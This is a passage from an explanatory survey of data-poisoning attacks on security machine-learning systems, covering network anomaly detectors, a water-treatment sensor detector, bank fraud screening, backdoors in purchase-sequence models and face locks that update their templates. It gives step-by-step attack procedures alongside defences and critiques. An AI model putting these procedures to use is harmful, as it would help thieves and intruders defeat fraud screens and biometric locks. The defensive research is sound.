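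A sudden 10 per cent rise might attract attention, so the researchers also spread the poisoning over many weeks, in what they named the Boiling Frog attack after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding everything the old model flagged. The attacker starts with a little chaff and increases it by a fixed percentage each week. At 15 per cent a week the amount doubles in five weeks, while at 1 per cent it takes about 70. The faster schedules substantially increased the number of missed attacks within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

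After the single-week attack, the detector still caught 72 per cent of the floods. An attacker who planned only one flood would therefore have prepared for a week to gain a roughly one-in-four chance of evading the detector. The victim would also notice a large flood without the detector, but an early alarm from the backbone gives the operator more time to respond.

As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced PCA with a more robust way of finding the normal subspace. Ordinary PCA squares every deviation, so a few extreme measurements can dominate the result. For example, the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.4. If an attacker raises the last reading to 60, the standard deviation becomes 20.2. Robust methods use measures that a minority of readings cannot change much, such as the median distance from the median, which is 1 in both cases.

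Rubinstein and colleagues report that heavy poisoning made the PCA detector little better than guessing, while the robust detector performed much better. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) adds that the robust detector had a much lower false-positive rate on poisoned data. The protection depends on the chaff looking unusual, because the median would move too if the attacker raised most of the readings.

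An attacker can also make a network defence block legitimate traffic. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that Chung and Mok designed against Autograph, a system that wrote blocking rules automatically. Autograph looked for computers that behaved as if a worm had infected them, then derived rules from the traffic they sent. An attacker could use a machine to scan the network so that it looked infected, then send packets resembling legitimate requests to some service. Autograph would learn to block the real requests. The rule would be far too broad, as Microsoft's signatures were in 2013.

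### False readings in a water plant

Anomaly detectors in factories and utilities often monitor the physical process as well as the network. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) studied an attacker who has taken over one water-level sensor. The attacker might want to report a low level while the tank is full, so that the controller keeps the inflow open and the tank overflows. Both the controller and the detector receive the false reading, and the detector would normally flag it.

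The detector was an autoencoder, the type of neural network that the malware drift monitor CADE also uses. It tries to reproduce the sensor readings and measures how far off it is. At each moment $k$ it takes the largest error across all the sensors and actuators $j$ it models, and it raises an alarm only if this error stays above a threshold $\tau$ for a whole window of $W+1$ moments:

$$\min_{k=t-W,\dots,t}\ \max_{j}\ \left|\hat{y}_{k,j} - y_{k,j}\right| > \tau$$

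Here $y$ is the reading and $\hat{y}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. Waiting for the whole window prevents short spikes from causing false alarms.

The operator retrains the detector only on data that triggered no alert, so each false signal must get past the current model before it can influence the next one. The attacker shifts the reported water level a little, waits for retraining, and shifts it again. The retrained model must also keep accepting normal readings, because a burst of false alarms would expose the attack.

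Kravchik and colleagues used data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research in Singapore. The dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. They chose seven attacks that involved falsifying a water level. The data for these attacks contained only the false levels, so the researchers recreated the attacks by making the same changes to normal data.

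They compared two ways of choosing the false signals. Interpolation moves each signal as far towards the planned attack as the detector allows. The back-gradient method calculates how a change to the signal would affect the retrained network. They tested both methods on all seven attacks and four versions of the detector, which modelled sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings. They used a stricter alarm threshold for three of the attacks, two of which had been too easy under the default.

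| Method | Successes at the default threshold, 0.2 | Successes at the stricter threshold, 0.1 | Poisoning steps when successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpolation | 16 of 16 | 9 of 12 | 1 to 39 |
| Back-gradient | 15 of 16 | 5 of 12 | 1 to 21 |

In total, interpolation succeeded in 25 of 28 cases and the back-gradient method in 20. The back-gradient method, which is more elaborate, had done better on artificial signals, where the sensors depended closely on each other, but interpolation did better on the plant data.

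The threshold made a large difference. The researchers had scaled the readings to a range of 1, so a threshold of 0.2 allowed a reconstruction error of a fifth of that range. They found that a threshold as low as 0.05 caused no false positives on the SWaT data, so an operator could have set a much tighter limit than either of those in the table. But the dataset contains only seven days of normal operation. A plant that runs for years would need some margin for worn sensors and seasonal changes, and an attacker could use that margin.

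Kravchik and colleagues retrained the detector after every poisoning step, so a 39-step attack required 39 retrainings. If the operator retrained weekly, the attacker would have to keep control of the sensor for nine months, though other successful attacks needed only one step. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, including when the operator would retrain it. They justify this by pointing out that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial plants.

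Kravchik and colleagues used only recorded data, so their experiment did not include the plant's response to the poisoning. A real controller would react to each false water level by opening valves or starting pumps, and the other sensors would register the effects. This might expose the attacker or damage the process before the planned attack. The researchers suggest a trial on a physical testbed next. Their methods were also too slow to calculate false readings in real time.

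Modelling longer sequences made poisoning more difficult and only slightly reduced detection performance. For one overflow attack, poisoning by interpolation took one step when the detector modelled two readings at a time, but 32 steps when it modelled 30. The detector's average F1 score on the attacks in the dataset was 0.828 with 30 readings, compared with 0.846 with single readings.

Running two detectors side by side also helped. On artificial signals, the attacker needed eight steps to defeat a detector that modelled two readings and five to defeat one that modelled 22. When either detector could raise the alarm, the attacker needed 62. A plant could run both fairly cheaply, although nobody has shown that the benefit would be as large on real equipment.

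### Botnet traffic with false labels

Some network detectors learn from labelled examples. In *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers that use network flows, which are summaries of connections, including details such as duration and number of bytes. They used a public dataset of more than 20 million flows from a monitored network, including traffic from seven families of botnets (groups of hijacked computers under remote control).

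Researchers assumed that an intruder had full access to the server that held an organisation's training data. The intruder added network flows that resembled a new malware variant and labelled them harmless. After retraining, three types of classifier became much worse at detecting the variant, which they had recognised fairly well before.

This result isn't surprising, because the researchers tested the classifiers on the same kind of flows that the intruder had labelled harmless. One of the classifiers used nearest neighbours, and it would accept almost any flow whose closest stored examples had been labelled harmless. The test also doesn't show whether the poisoning affected the detection of other malware. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves argue that somebody who can modify a detector doesn't need adversarial attacks, and an intruder who can write to its training database is close to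 being able to modify it.

In the same study, an evasion attack, which requires no such access, cut the detection rate to about a third of its original value by slightly increasing the duration and size of the botnet's connections.

To protect the database, they proposed storing the data in a disguised form. For example, the organisation could double every duration and divide every byte count by ten before storing a flow, then reverse this at training time. If an intruder who didn't know this inserted a flow of 2 seconds and 240 bytes, the classifier would learn from one of 1 second and 2,400 bytes. In their test, this greatly reduced the effect of the poisoning. But an intruder who can read the database could work out the disguise by comparing stored flows with traffic they had sent. A cryptographic signature on each record would let the organisation reject the inserted flows, unless the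 intruder also had the key.

### Detectors that several organisations train together

Organisations can also use federated learning to train a detector jointly without showing each other their data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the new model to everyone. This protects confidential traffic records, but the coordinator can't check the data behind the changes. An attacker who controls a participant can send changes that no real traffic would produce.

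Suppose a coordinator updates a model by averaging the changes submitted by ten equally weighted participants. If nine submit no change to a certain value and a malicious tenth submits an increase of 10, the value rises by 1. If the coordinator limited each participant's change to 1, the malicious participant could raise the value by only 0.1 per round. It could still produce the full increase of 1 in ten rounds, through the same slow drift as in a single detector, if the honest participants' later updates did not pull the value back.

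F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes how one participant could poison a shared model of which programs normally start which other programs on a computer. The model treats rare pairs of programs as suspicious. An attacker could add many other rare pairs to their own part of the model, which lowers the anomaly thresholds, so a pair must be rarer to be flagged. Suppose a system flags the rarest 1 per cent of 10,000 pairs, and the attack uses the 60th rarest. If the attacker invents 100 pairs that are rarer still, the system flags the 101 rarest and misses the pair used in the attack, which is now the 160th rarest.

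F-Secure also mentions an attack that uses negative counts. The coordinator can easily stop this by discarding any update that contains a negative count, since a program can't start another program a negative number of times. Invented rare pairs are harder to recognise because real computers produce rare pairs too.

The coordinator could also replace the average with the median. In the example with ten participants, the median change is zero, so the malicious update has no effect. But the median would also ignore the update from an honest participant who was the first to see a new kind of attack, and such early warnings are one of the main reasons to train a detector together.

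## Bank and online-shop fraud screening

A bank may need months to find out whether a payment was fraudulent, and sometimes it never does. Until then, a fraudulent payment that gets past the screen can enter the next training set labeled as legitimate.

### How a payment gets its label

Fraud screening relies partly on the customer's payment history. Ventura's master's thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2022), describes how a bank combines a new payment with earlier ones, passes the result to a model, and executes or rejects the payment based on the model's output. Many banks and shops also hold doubtful payments until an investigator has reviewed them or the customer has confirmed them. Ventura adds that most organisations still rely mainly on hand-written rules, because rules work well against known patterns.

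The label often comes later. An investigator may confirm a fraud, a customer may complain, or a cardholder's dispute may lead to a chargeback. If none of this happens, the payment usually counts as legitimate. Each route can produce wrong labels:

| Event | Likely label | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fraud passes and the victim never reports it | Legitimate | The label is wrong and stays wrong |
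| A fraud passes and the victim reports it late | Legitimate, then fraudulent | The label is wrong at every retraining before the report |
| A customer disputes a purchase they really made | Fraudulent | The model learns to distrust normal behaviour |
| The screen blocks a payment and nobody investigates | Fraudulent, or none | Nobody learns whether the screen was right |

Suppose a shop suffers 100 frauds a week, and victims' reports arrive evenly over the following 12 weeks. If the shop trains its model on the last 12 weeks of payments, only about half of the 1,200 frauds will have the correct label. It could wait 12 weeks before using any payment for training, but the training data would then include no examples of schemes that began in the last 12 weeks.

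A blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback, so the shop can't tell from the lack of one that it blocked an honest customer. If it labels all blocked payments as fraud when training its next model, that model will tend to repeat the old one's mistakes. The shop could let through a small random sample of suspicious payments to learn which are fraudulent, but it would have to pay for the frauds among them.

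### Stealing from 30 customers in Milan

Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano tested how much an attacker could gain from missed frauds. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated an attacker who controls the online banking of 30 customers, for example through malware. The attacker can read the victims' past payments and send transfers in their names, but can't choose any labels. The attack repeats four steps:

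1. The attacker studies how much each victim usually sends, and when.
2. The attacker drafts a transfer that fits this pattern and tests it on a substitute model. If the substitute flags it, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again.
3. The attacker sends the transfers that pass. If the bank's model flags one, the bank freezes that victim's account.
4. Any transfers that the bank's model misses enter the next training set as legitimate. After the retraining, the attacker tries larger or more frequent transfers.

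The data came from one Italian bank. The attacker trained the substitute on 588,211 transfers from 2012 and 2013, and the bank's models used 475,767 transfers from October 2014 to February 2015. The researchers added artificial frauds to both datasets to bring the share of fraud to about 1 per cent. At most 627 of the roughly 4,800 frauds in the later dataset were real.

Paladini and colleagues compared three levels of knowledge. With full knowledge, the attacker's substitute model is an exact copy of the bank's. With partial knowledge, the attacker knows which features the bank's model uses and when the bank retrains it. With no knowledge, the attacker has only some of the victims' past payments and the older dataset. Even this attacker has some knowledge of the bank, since the older dataset comes from the same bank. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers would struggle to get such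 data and that the two datasets resemble each other.

The table gives results for the greediest of three strategies, the one in which the attacker raised the amounts fastest. Each simulated attack lasted eight weeks, the bank retrained its model every two weeks, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| Bank's model | Legitimate payments wrongly flagged, without an attack | Stolen with no knowledge | Victims the model eventually protected, same case | Stolen with full knowledge |
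| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active learning (random forest plus autoencoder) | 9.4% | €62,549 | 84% | €279,612 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €65,107 | 91% | €347,093 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €238,913 | 70% | €871,092 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €264,530 | 71% | €468,046 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €273,443 | 60% | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €349,876 | 57% | €1,029,231 |

An attacker with full knowledge was never caught, because the substitute rejected every transfer that the bank's model would have flagged. When the attacker had no knowledge, the substitute rejected about nine out of ten drafts, and the bank's models missed between 49 and 83 per cent of the transfers the attacker sent. Partial knowledge did not consistently help the attacker. Across the three strategies, weekly takings grew by an average of 21 to 128 per cent.

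Paladini and colleagues conclude that simpler models, such as logistic regression and the support vector machine, let the attacker steal the most. But the two models that lost the least money also flagged the most legitimate payments, and the one that lost the most flagged the fewest. Part of the difference may therefore come from how suspicious each model was. All six were more suspicious than many banks would accept, because the researchers tuned them to keep this cost low:

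$$\text{Cost} = FP + k \cdot FN$$

$FP$ is the number of false positives and $FN$ the number of missed frauds. The researchers set $k$ to the ratio of legitimate payments to frauds, so one missed fraud counted as much as nearly 100 false positives.

### Did the attack change the model?

With no knowledge, the attacker got about 55 to 113 poisoned transfers into the bank's data, or 0.011 to 0.024 per cent of all payments. Recent payments had more weight in training, but the newest counted only about twice as much as the oldest. So few examples might not noticeably change a model trained on hundreds of thousands of payments.

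Another possible explanation is that the models compare each payment with the customer's earlier payments that were treated as legitimate, including any frauds the bank missed. Suppose a customer made ten payments of €200 last month, and the screen then misses frauds of €500, €700 and €900. The customer's average payment rises from €200 to €315. Another transfer of €900 is now €585 above the average instead of €700, so it looks more normal even if the model has not been retrained.

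This would be closer to evasion than to data poisoning, because the attacker would have changed the customer's record and not the model. The study doesn't separate the two effects, because it compares weekly retraining with retraining every two weeks but doesn't include a model that keeps updating customers' histories without being retrained. The two schedules gave similar results, except for the neural network when the attacker had full knowledge. It lost between €728,843 and €913,697 with weekly retraining, almost double what it lost with the slower schedule, so retraining seems to have mattered at least in that case.

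Paladini and colleagues also assume that a victim is protected only if the model flags a fraud, on the grounds that bank staff usually review only flagged payments. But customers can complain too. Against the support vector machine, the greedy attacker with no knowledge made about 113 successful transfers averaging roughly €3,100. Many people would notice a missing €3,100 within eight weeks. Their complaints would stop the thefts from their accounts and let the bank correct the labels before the next retraining.

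Ventura's thesis makes the same difficulty more obvious. Using a cautious strategy, a simulated attacker with full knowledge and a better substitute model stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from only 15 victims, through domestic transfers in up to eight weeks. That is an average of at least €65,000 per victim. The sums show how badly a model can fail when nobody corrects it, but they aren't a realistic estimate of what a gang could steal.

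### Training on invented frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence based on adversarial training, which means showing a model examples of an attack before it happens. The bank takes real payments and changes details that an attacker would find hard to imitate, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection, but leaves the amount and time unchanged. It then keeps the altered payments that its current model fails to flag, labels them "fraudulent" and retrains the model.

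This table shows the effect on the greedy attacker:

| Bank's model | Stolen with no knowledge | Change | Stolen with full knowledge | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active learning | €54,517 | −13% | €210,141 | −25% |
| Random forest | €4,330 | −93% | €126,509 | −64% |
| Logistic regression | €36,243 | −85% | €360,892 | −59% |
| XGBoost | €0 | −100% | €146,059 | −69% |
| Neural network | €151,071 | −45% | €374,888 | −23% |
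| Support vector machine | €30,637 | −91% | €161,967 | −84% |

The large reductions are convincing, but small differences may be due to chance. When the researchers tried to remove poisoned payments with anomaly detection, the amount stolen by attackers with no knowledge changed by between −19 and +46 per cent, depending on the model and method. They attribute these swings mainly to the random choice of victims. The 13 per cent improvement for active learning and a 32 per cent deterioration when the attacker was more cautious are both well within that range.

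Anomaly detection failed because the attacker chooses payments that are normal for the victim. A standard form of adversarial training, developed for image classifiers, did not consistently help either.

The successful defence increased false positives by 13 to 83 per cent, depending on the model. A bank that wrongly flags 5,000 of every 100,000 legitimate payments would wrongly flag about 5,700 to 9,100 with the defence. Each extra alarm means a delayed payment or more work for an investigator. Paladini and colleagues don't compare the defence with lowering the models' thresholds until they raise the same number of alarms, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the invented frauds.

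The defence mostly stopped the first fraud against each victim, but once one had passed, it was less effective against later ones. For the support vector machine, the attacker's weekly takings grew by 204 per cent with the defence and 105 per cent without it, although the total was far smaller with the defence. The bank must also start with a clean set of payments and a good idea of what the attacker will do. It knows that a thief must send the money to a different account, which gives it an advantage over defenders who can't predict any part of an attack.

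### Paid orders and late payments

An online shop can screen orders with a model that predicts whether the customer will pay, trained on records labelled by whether past customers paid. F-Secure's *Data poisoning in action* describes two ways to mislead such a model.

In the first, the attacker orders goods and pays for them, using the name, address and other details planned for the later frauds. After the next retraining, the screen associates those details with paid orders, and the attacker stops paying. The preparation may not cost much. An attacker who buys goods for €2,000 and resells them for €1,600 loses €400.

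The second method changes an existing label. The attacker leaves an order unpaid until the shop records it as fraudulent, then pays, and the shop changes the label to "legitimate". Persuading customer support to correct the record could have the same effect. The new label is true in that the shop got its money, but the training data now includes suspicious behaviour labelled as legitimate. A shop could avoid this by recording late payment as a separate outcome, but it would then treat honest customers who forget their bills less favourably.

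The shop is only an illustration. F-Secure measured the attacks on an artificial dataset of 200 points with two features and two classes. It compared logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line, with a support vector machine that could draw a curved boundary.

| | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before an availability attack | 91.5% | 95% |
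| Accuracy after it | 53% | 81.5% |
| Poisoned points needed to misclassify one chosen point | 21 | 12 |

The 21 and 12 points equal 10.5 and 6 per cent of the original training set. F-Secure calls the attack on a single point a backdoor, but it needs no trigger, so it is an ordinary targeted attack. A curved boundary can bend around a few wrong examples and stay correct elsewhere, while a straight one has to shift for every customer. A model with a curved boundary is therefore harder to degrade as a whole but easier to mislead about one customer.

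The Milan results were the opposite. The attack was also targeted, but much more money was lost with logistic regression and a support vector machine with a straight boundary than with the random forest, which can draw complicated boundaries. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question. The Milan attacker had to get past each model before poisoning it, and the random forest was more likely to flag transactions as fraud from the start.

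An attacker who can change labels directly can do more damage. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that a model caught 88 per cent of fraudulent insurance claims before poisoning and 47 per cent afterwards, while its accuracy fell from 97.2 to 74.5 per cent. According to a survey, *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, the poisoning consisted of flipping labels at random. An attacker would normally need access to the insurer's records to do this.

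Those figures may exaggerate the damage. Together with the paper's F1 scores, they imply that the share of test claims labelled fraudulent rose from about 8 per cent before the attack to about 20 per cent after it. If the researchers also changed labels in the test data, some of the answers counted as mistakes were correct.

### Purchases that act as a trigger

Some financial models process a customer's purchases in order, much as a language model processes words. Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, planted backdoors in four types of neural network that work this way. The models' only information about each purchase was its merchant category code, a number for the kind of business.

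In the basic attack, the researchers added one or two rare codes to the end of 10 per cent of the training histories and reversed the labels. A customer could later activate the backdoor by buying something from the kinds of business that matched the codes. One to three codes were usually enough. More common codes also worked, but the attacker needed more of them.

The researchers also tried to make the backdoor harder to notice. In one version, they started from a clean model and changed only the numbers that represent the rare codes, so the model treated every customer without those codes exactly as before. This worked well on one of three datasets, where the models gave the attacker's chosen answer for 82 to 86 per cent of histories with the trigger. On the other two, they did so for 41 to 76 per cent.

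Another version contained a separate component that detected the trigger and switched to the attacker's answer. The attack succeeded in 95 to almost 100 per cent of cases. On ordinary histories, this version gave the same answer as a clean model 71 to 89 per cent of the time, so a bank that compared the two would still find many decisions that differed.

These models predicted whether customers would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to and whether they were married. None was designed to detect fraud. The models' accuracy was only 55 to 64 per cent on datasets where guessing would give about 50. Backdoors might be harder to plant in a model that has learned strong evidence of fraud, but the experiment can't show whether this is true.

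A customer can easily make the right purchases, but can't easily reverse the labels on a tenth of the training data. The more effective version of the attack also requires building the model. An employee or a software supplier could do this, but an ordinary fraudster would have to rely on missed frauds and wait.

### Account networks and models shared by banks

Investigators often catch money launderers through the connections between accounts, and some newer models learn from whole networks of payments. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) proposes a backdoor triggered by a connection. In its cryptocurrency example, a model with the backdoor classifies the attacker's account as legitimate if it uses the same smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) as a particular trigger account. Making this connection might take only one transaction, but someone must first plant the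 backdoor during training.

Other experiments on networks don't show that payment models can be poisoned. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) considers launderers who redirect illegal transfers to other accounts involved in laundering. They know everything about the model, but it has already been trained, so this is evasion rather than poisoning. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses data on fake reviews, fake news and medical insurance to simulate gangs that disguise their members by adding accounts and connections.

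Banks can also train a fraud model together through federated learning. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) divided a public set of 284,807 card payments among ten simulated banks. The shared model caught 91.2 per cent of frauds, while models that the banks trained alone caught 68 per cent on average.

The system checks that the banks' updates are consistent, but according to the paper, this doesn't detect malicious updates. A bank that honestly trains on poisoned payments would pass the check because its calculations are correct. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) assumes that all participants are honest and doesn't test poisoning.

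The latter paper suggests that the main benefit of sharing is detecting kinds of fraud that a single bank would miss. This also creates a weakness, because if only one bank has seen a scheme and has labelled its payments "legitimate", the other banks have no examples to correct the error.

### The cost of an attack

Poisoning a bank's model from outside requires stolen accounts, accounts to receive the money and enough data to build a useful substitute for the model. The attacker can't see the bank's model and learns about it mainly from which transfers succeed. A fixed rule or an investigator may also stop an attempt. For example, a rule that holds any first transfer above €1,000 to a new recipient would still apply after the model had been poisoned.

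However, the poisoning itself can be profitable. In the Milan attack, every poisoned example is a successful theft. The attacker doesn't need to believe the poisoning will work in the long term, since stealing a little and then trying to steal more makes sense anyway.

For the same reason, a fraudster may need only evasion. Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023), in *FRAUDability*, studied more than three million purchases from a real online platform and added artificial frauds. Without any poisoning, 92 to 98 per cent of their crafted frauds got past a detector they had trained themselves. They also built a model to predict which customers' spending habits would hide fraud best. Choosing victims this way increased the amount stolen by 30 per cent with crafted frauds and by 166 per cent with frauds inserted at random. The Milan attacker chose victims roughly at random, so a real attacker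 might do better.

### Account warming

Fraudsters commonly "warm" accounts. They open or take over an account, make ordinary purchases for weeks or months, and commit the fraud once the account looks established. This resembles F-Secure's first attack and shows that some criminals are patient enough to build a good history.

But account warming usually works without changing the model. A screen that already rates customers with many paid orders as low-risk will rate a warmed account the same way once the account has enough paid orders. Account warming becomes poisoning only if the shop retrains on those orders and the new model is more likely to accept similar frauds, for instance from a new account that uses the same delivery address.

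That effect may not last. Suppose a gang places ten paid orders from each of 1,000 accounts, then one fraudulent order from each. Before the frauds, the training data contain 10,000 legitimate orders from the group and no fraud. Once the shop has labelled the frauds correctly, 1,000 of the group's 11,000 orders are fraudulent, or about 9 per cent. If the accounts share a recognisable feature, the next model should treat that feature as a sign of fraud. The gang therefore has the most to gain between the retraining and the first complaints, and slower complaints lengthen that period.

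Paladini and colleagues, F-Secure, and Ermilova and colleagues all describe simulated attacks, and none names a bank or payment company that has confirmed a real one. To confirm one, a company would need to show that a model trained without the suspect payments catches frauds that its current model misses, with both models using the same customer histories. Ordinary fraud from a warmed account wouldn't be enough.

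## Face authentication that updates its stored template

A face lock may start with only ten pictures of its owner. If it then adds a single sample from an attacker, that sample makes up about 9 per cent of its data. A bank's fraud model learns from hundreds of thousands of payments, so one attacker's transfers make up a much smaller share.

### From a face to a distance

A neural network turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The widely used FaceNet network produces 512 numbers. Developers train the network on photographs of thousands of people until it produces more similar lists for pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. The lock uses the trained network on faces that were not in the training data. A backdoor in the network would be a different attack from poisoning a stored template, because it could affect every lock that uses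 that network.

When the owner sets up the lock, it stores the embeddings of one or more pictures as the template. At each later attempt, it compares the new picture $x$ with the template $c$ and unlocks if

$$\|f(x) - c\| \leq t$$

Here $f$ is the network, the bars stand for distance, and $t$ is the acceptance limit. Raising $t$ makes the system reject the owner less often but lets in more strangers. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the limit where it rejects owners as often as it accepts strangers.

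People's faces change as they age, grow beards or start wearing glasses, so a fixed template gradually becomes a worse match. Better networks have not removed the problem. In a doctoral thesis on self-updating templates, Orru lists ageing, expression, pose and lighting among the changes that still reduce accuracy, and warns that updating risks adding impostors' faces to the template.

An unsupervised update uses any new sample that matches the template well enough, which is convenient for the owner. A supervised update also requires separate proof of identity, such as a passcode. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) gives the example of Windows Hello, which required a PIN or password before it updated the template.

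### An attack on a line

To simplify the attack, suppose each face is a single number instead of 512, with the owner at 0 and the attacker at 1.8. The template starts at 0, and the lock accepts any face within 1 of it. Each accepted sample moves the template 0.3 of the distance to that sample. The lock rejects the attacker's own face, but the attacker can use disguises to produce faces between the owner's and their own, and always presents one that is 0.9 from the current template.

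| Sample | Position of the sample | Template afterwards | Distance to the owner | Distance to the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

After three samples, the lock accepts both people, but this doesn't last if the lock keeps updating its template. If the attacker unlocks it once without a disguise, the template moves to about 1.11 and the lock rejects the owner. If the owner unlocks it first, the template moves back to about 0.57 and the lock rejects the attacker.

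Other update rules give different results:

| Rule | Samples the attacker needs |
| --- | --- |
| The template moves by 0.3 of the distance | 3 |
| The template is the average of all samples, starting with ten at 0 | 16 |
| The lock keeps every sample and accepts a face within 1 of any of them | 1 |
| The template moves by 0.3 of the distance, but only for samples within 1 of the enrolled face | 5 |
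| The same, but only for samples within 0.7 of the enrolled face | The attack fails |

A lock that keeps separate samples and compares each new face with the nearest one is the easiest to poison, because a single sample at 0.9 is close enough to both people. The owner's samples also stay in the template, so they never have trouble unlocking it and have no reason to suspect anything.

Averaging all the samples slows the attack, as it does for network detectors. A check against the original enrolment can stop it, but only if the limit is strict enough. With a limit of 1, the template can still move past 0.8, where the lock starts to accept the attacker. A limit of 0.7 keeps the attacker at least 1.1 from the template, but an owner whose face slowly changes by more than 1.7 will have to enrol again.

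### Printed faces and a moving average

As far as they knew, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) were the first to describe this attack on biometric systems, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*. They simulated an attacker who knows everything about the system, including the victim's template, and holds a series of printed faces up to the camera.

The researchers took 60 webcam pictures of each of 40 people and treated each person as an attacker against every other, which gave 1,560 attacker-victim pairs. The system turned each picture into numbers using principal component analysis, an older method than neural networks. It stored the average of ten pictures as the template and gave each later sample a fixed weight of one tenth when updating it.

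Before the attack, the system accepted an impostor about 1 per cent of the time. After five printed faces, it accepted the attacker's bare face in 10 to 20 per cent of cases, and after ten, in close to half of cases for most victims. Owners hardly noticed the first five samples, but after ten, the system rejected most owners much more often. Most attacks replaced the victim's template completely within 10 to 20 samples. When the system averaged all past samples instead, this took far more. Starting with five pictures instead of ten halved the number needed.

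The system performed poorly even without an attack, accepting some owners less than half of the time. Biggio and colleagues had also set a stricter threshold for updating than for unlocking, and most people's templates never met it in ordinary use, so they never changed. Updating therefore added risk with little benefit. In the simulation, only the attacker used the system during the attack.

A follow-up paper, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), reports that the attack also works against other matching methods, against systems that store several templates per person, and when the attacker has less knowledge.

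Lovisotto and colleagues object that an attacker who can fool the camera with a printed face could print a picture of the owner and use it every time. They add that an owner whom the system keeps rejecting will probably enrol again, which erases the attacker's changes to the stored template.

*Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) proposed a defence against this kind of drift, and *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) describes it in detail. After each update, the system measures how far the template has moved over the last few updates. If it has moved too far, the system restores the older template and can alert an administrator. In a test with one attacker and one victim, the defence detected the attack after four updates.

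Russu acknowledges that an attacker can avoid this by taking smaller steps, although the attack would then need many more samples. In the line example, suppose the lock restores the old template if it has moved more than 0.5 in three updates. Samples presented 0.9 away move it by 0.81, so the lock restores the old template. Samples 0.5 away move it by only 0.45, and six of them are enough for the attacker to get in. A lower limit would slow the attack further, but would also undo legitimate updates more often.

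### A series of coloured glasses

Lovisotto and colleagues, from the University of Oxford, designed a more realistic attack, which they presented at the European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020. Their attacker stands in front of the camera wearing glasses with a specially coloured frame. The idea comes from earlier research in which such frames made a face-recognition system mistake one person for another. The attack has four steps:

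1. The attacker takes pictures of their own face and finds one picture of the owner, for instance on social media.
2. A program searches for frame colours $\delta$ that bring the attacker's picture $x$ closer to the owner's picture $y$. It tries to make $\|f(x + \delta) - f(y)\|$ small and saves the designs it passes through on the way.
3. The attacker chooses a design that should just satisfy the lock. If the lock accepts the attacker, it adds the sample to the template.
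4. The lock now accepts faces slightly more like the attacker's, so the next frame can be a weaker disguise. The attacker repeats the process until the lock accepts them without glasses.

In the main test, the attacker knew the network, the matching rule and the acceptance limit, but not the template or the pictures used to create it. The attacker practised on ten other pairs of people to judge which designs would succeed. The system then accepted between 79 and 83 per cent of the chosen designs, depending on the network.

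The researchers ran all of these experiments on photographs. They added the frames digitally, covering about 8.6 per cent of each picture, and did not test printed glasses on a real lock. They optimised the frames for smooth, printable colours and designed each one to work across many pictures of the attacker, but lighting, camera noise and printing errors could still move a sample away from where the attacker wanted it.

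The researchers used a public dataset with pictures of 500 people. They set the acceptance limits using 100 of them and drew 1,000 attacker–victim pairs from the other 400. Each template started with ten pictures of the owner. The system added every sample it accepted to the template and never deleted any.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) with three matching rules. One rule measured the distance to the average of the stored samples, another measured the distance to the nearest stored sample, and the third used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the stored samples. The equal error rates were between 0.9 and 3.0 per cent, so these systems were much more accurate than the one from 2012.

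An attack counted as successful if the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table shows the range of success rates across the three networks, with failed attempts included in the total.

| Matching rule | Weight of the samples | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Equal | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average | Recent samples count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
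| Nearest sample | Equal | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample | Recent samples count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Support vector machine | Equal | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Support vector machine | Recent samples count more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

As in the line example, the nearest-sample rule was by far the easiest to poison. Giving more weight to recent samples usually helped the attacker, because it made the enrolled pictures count for less.

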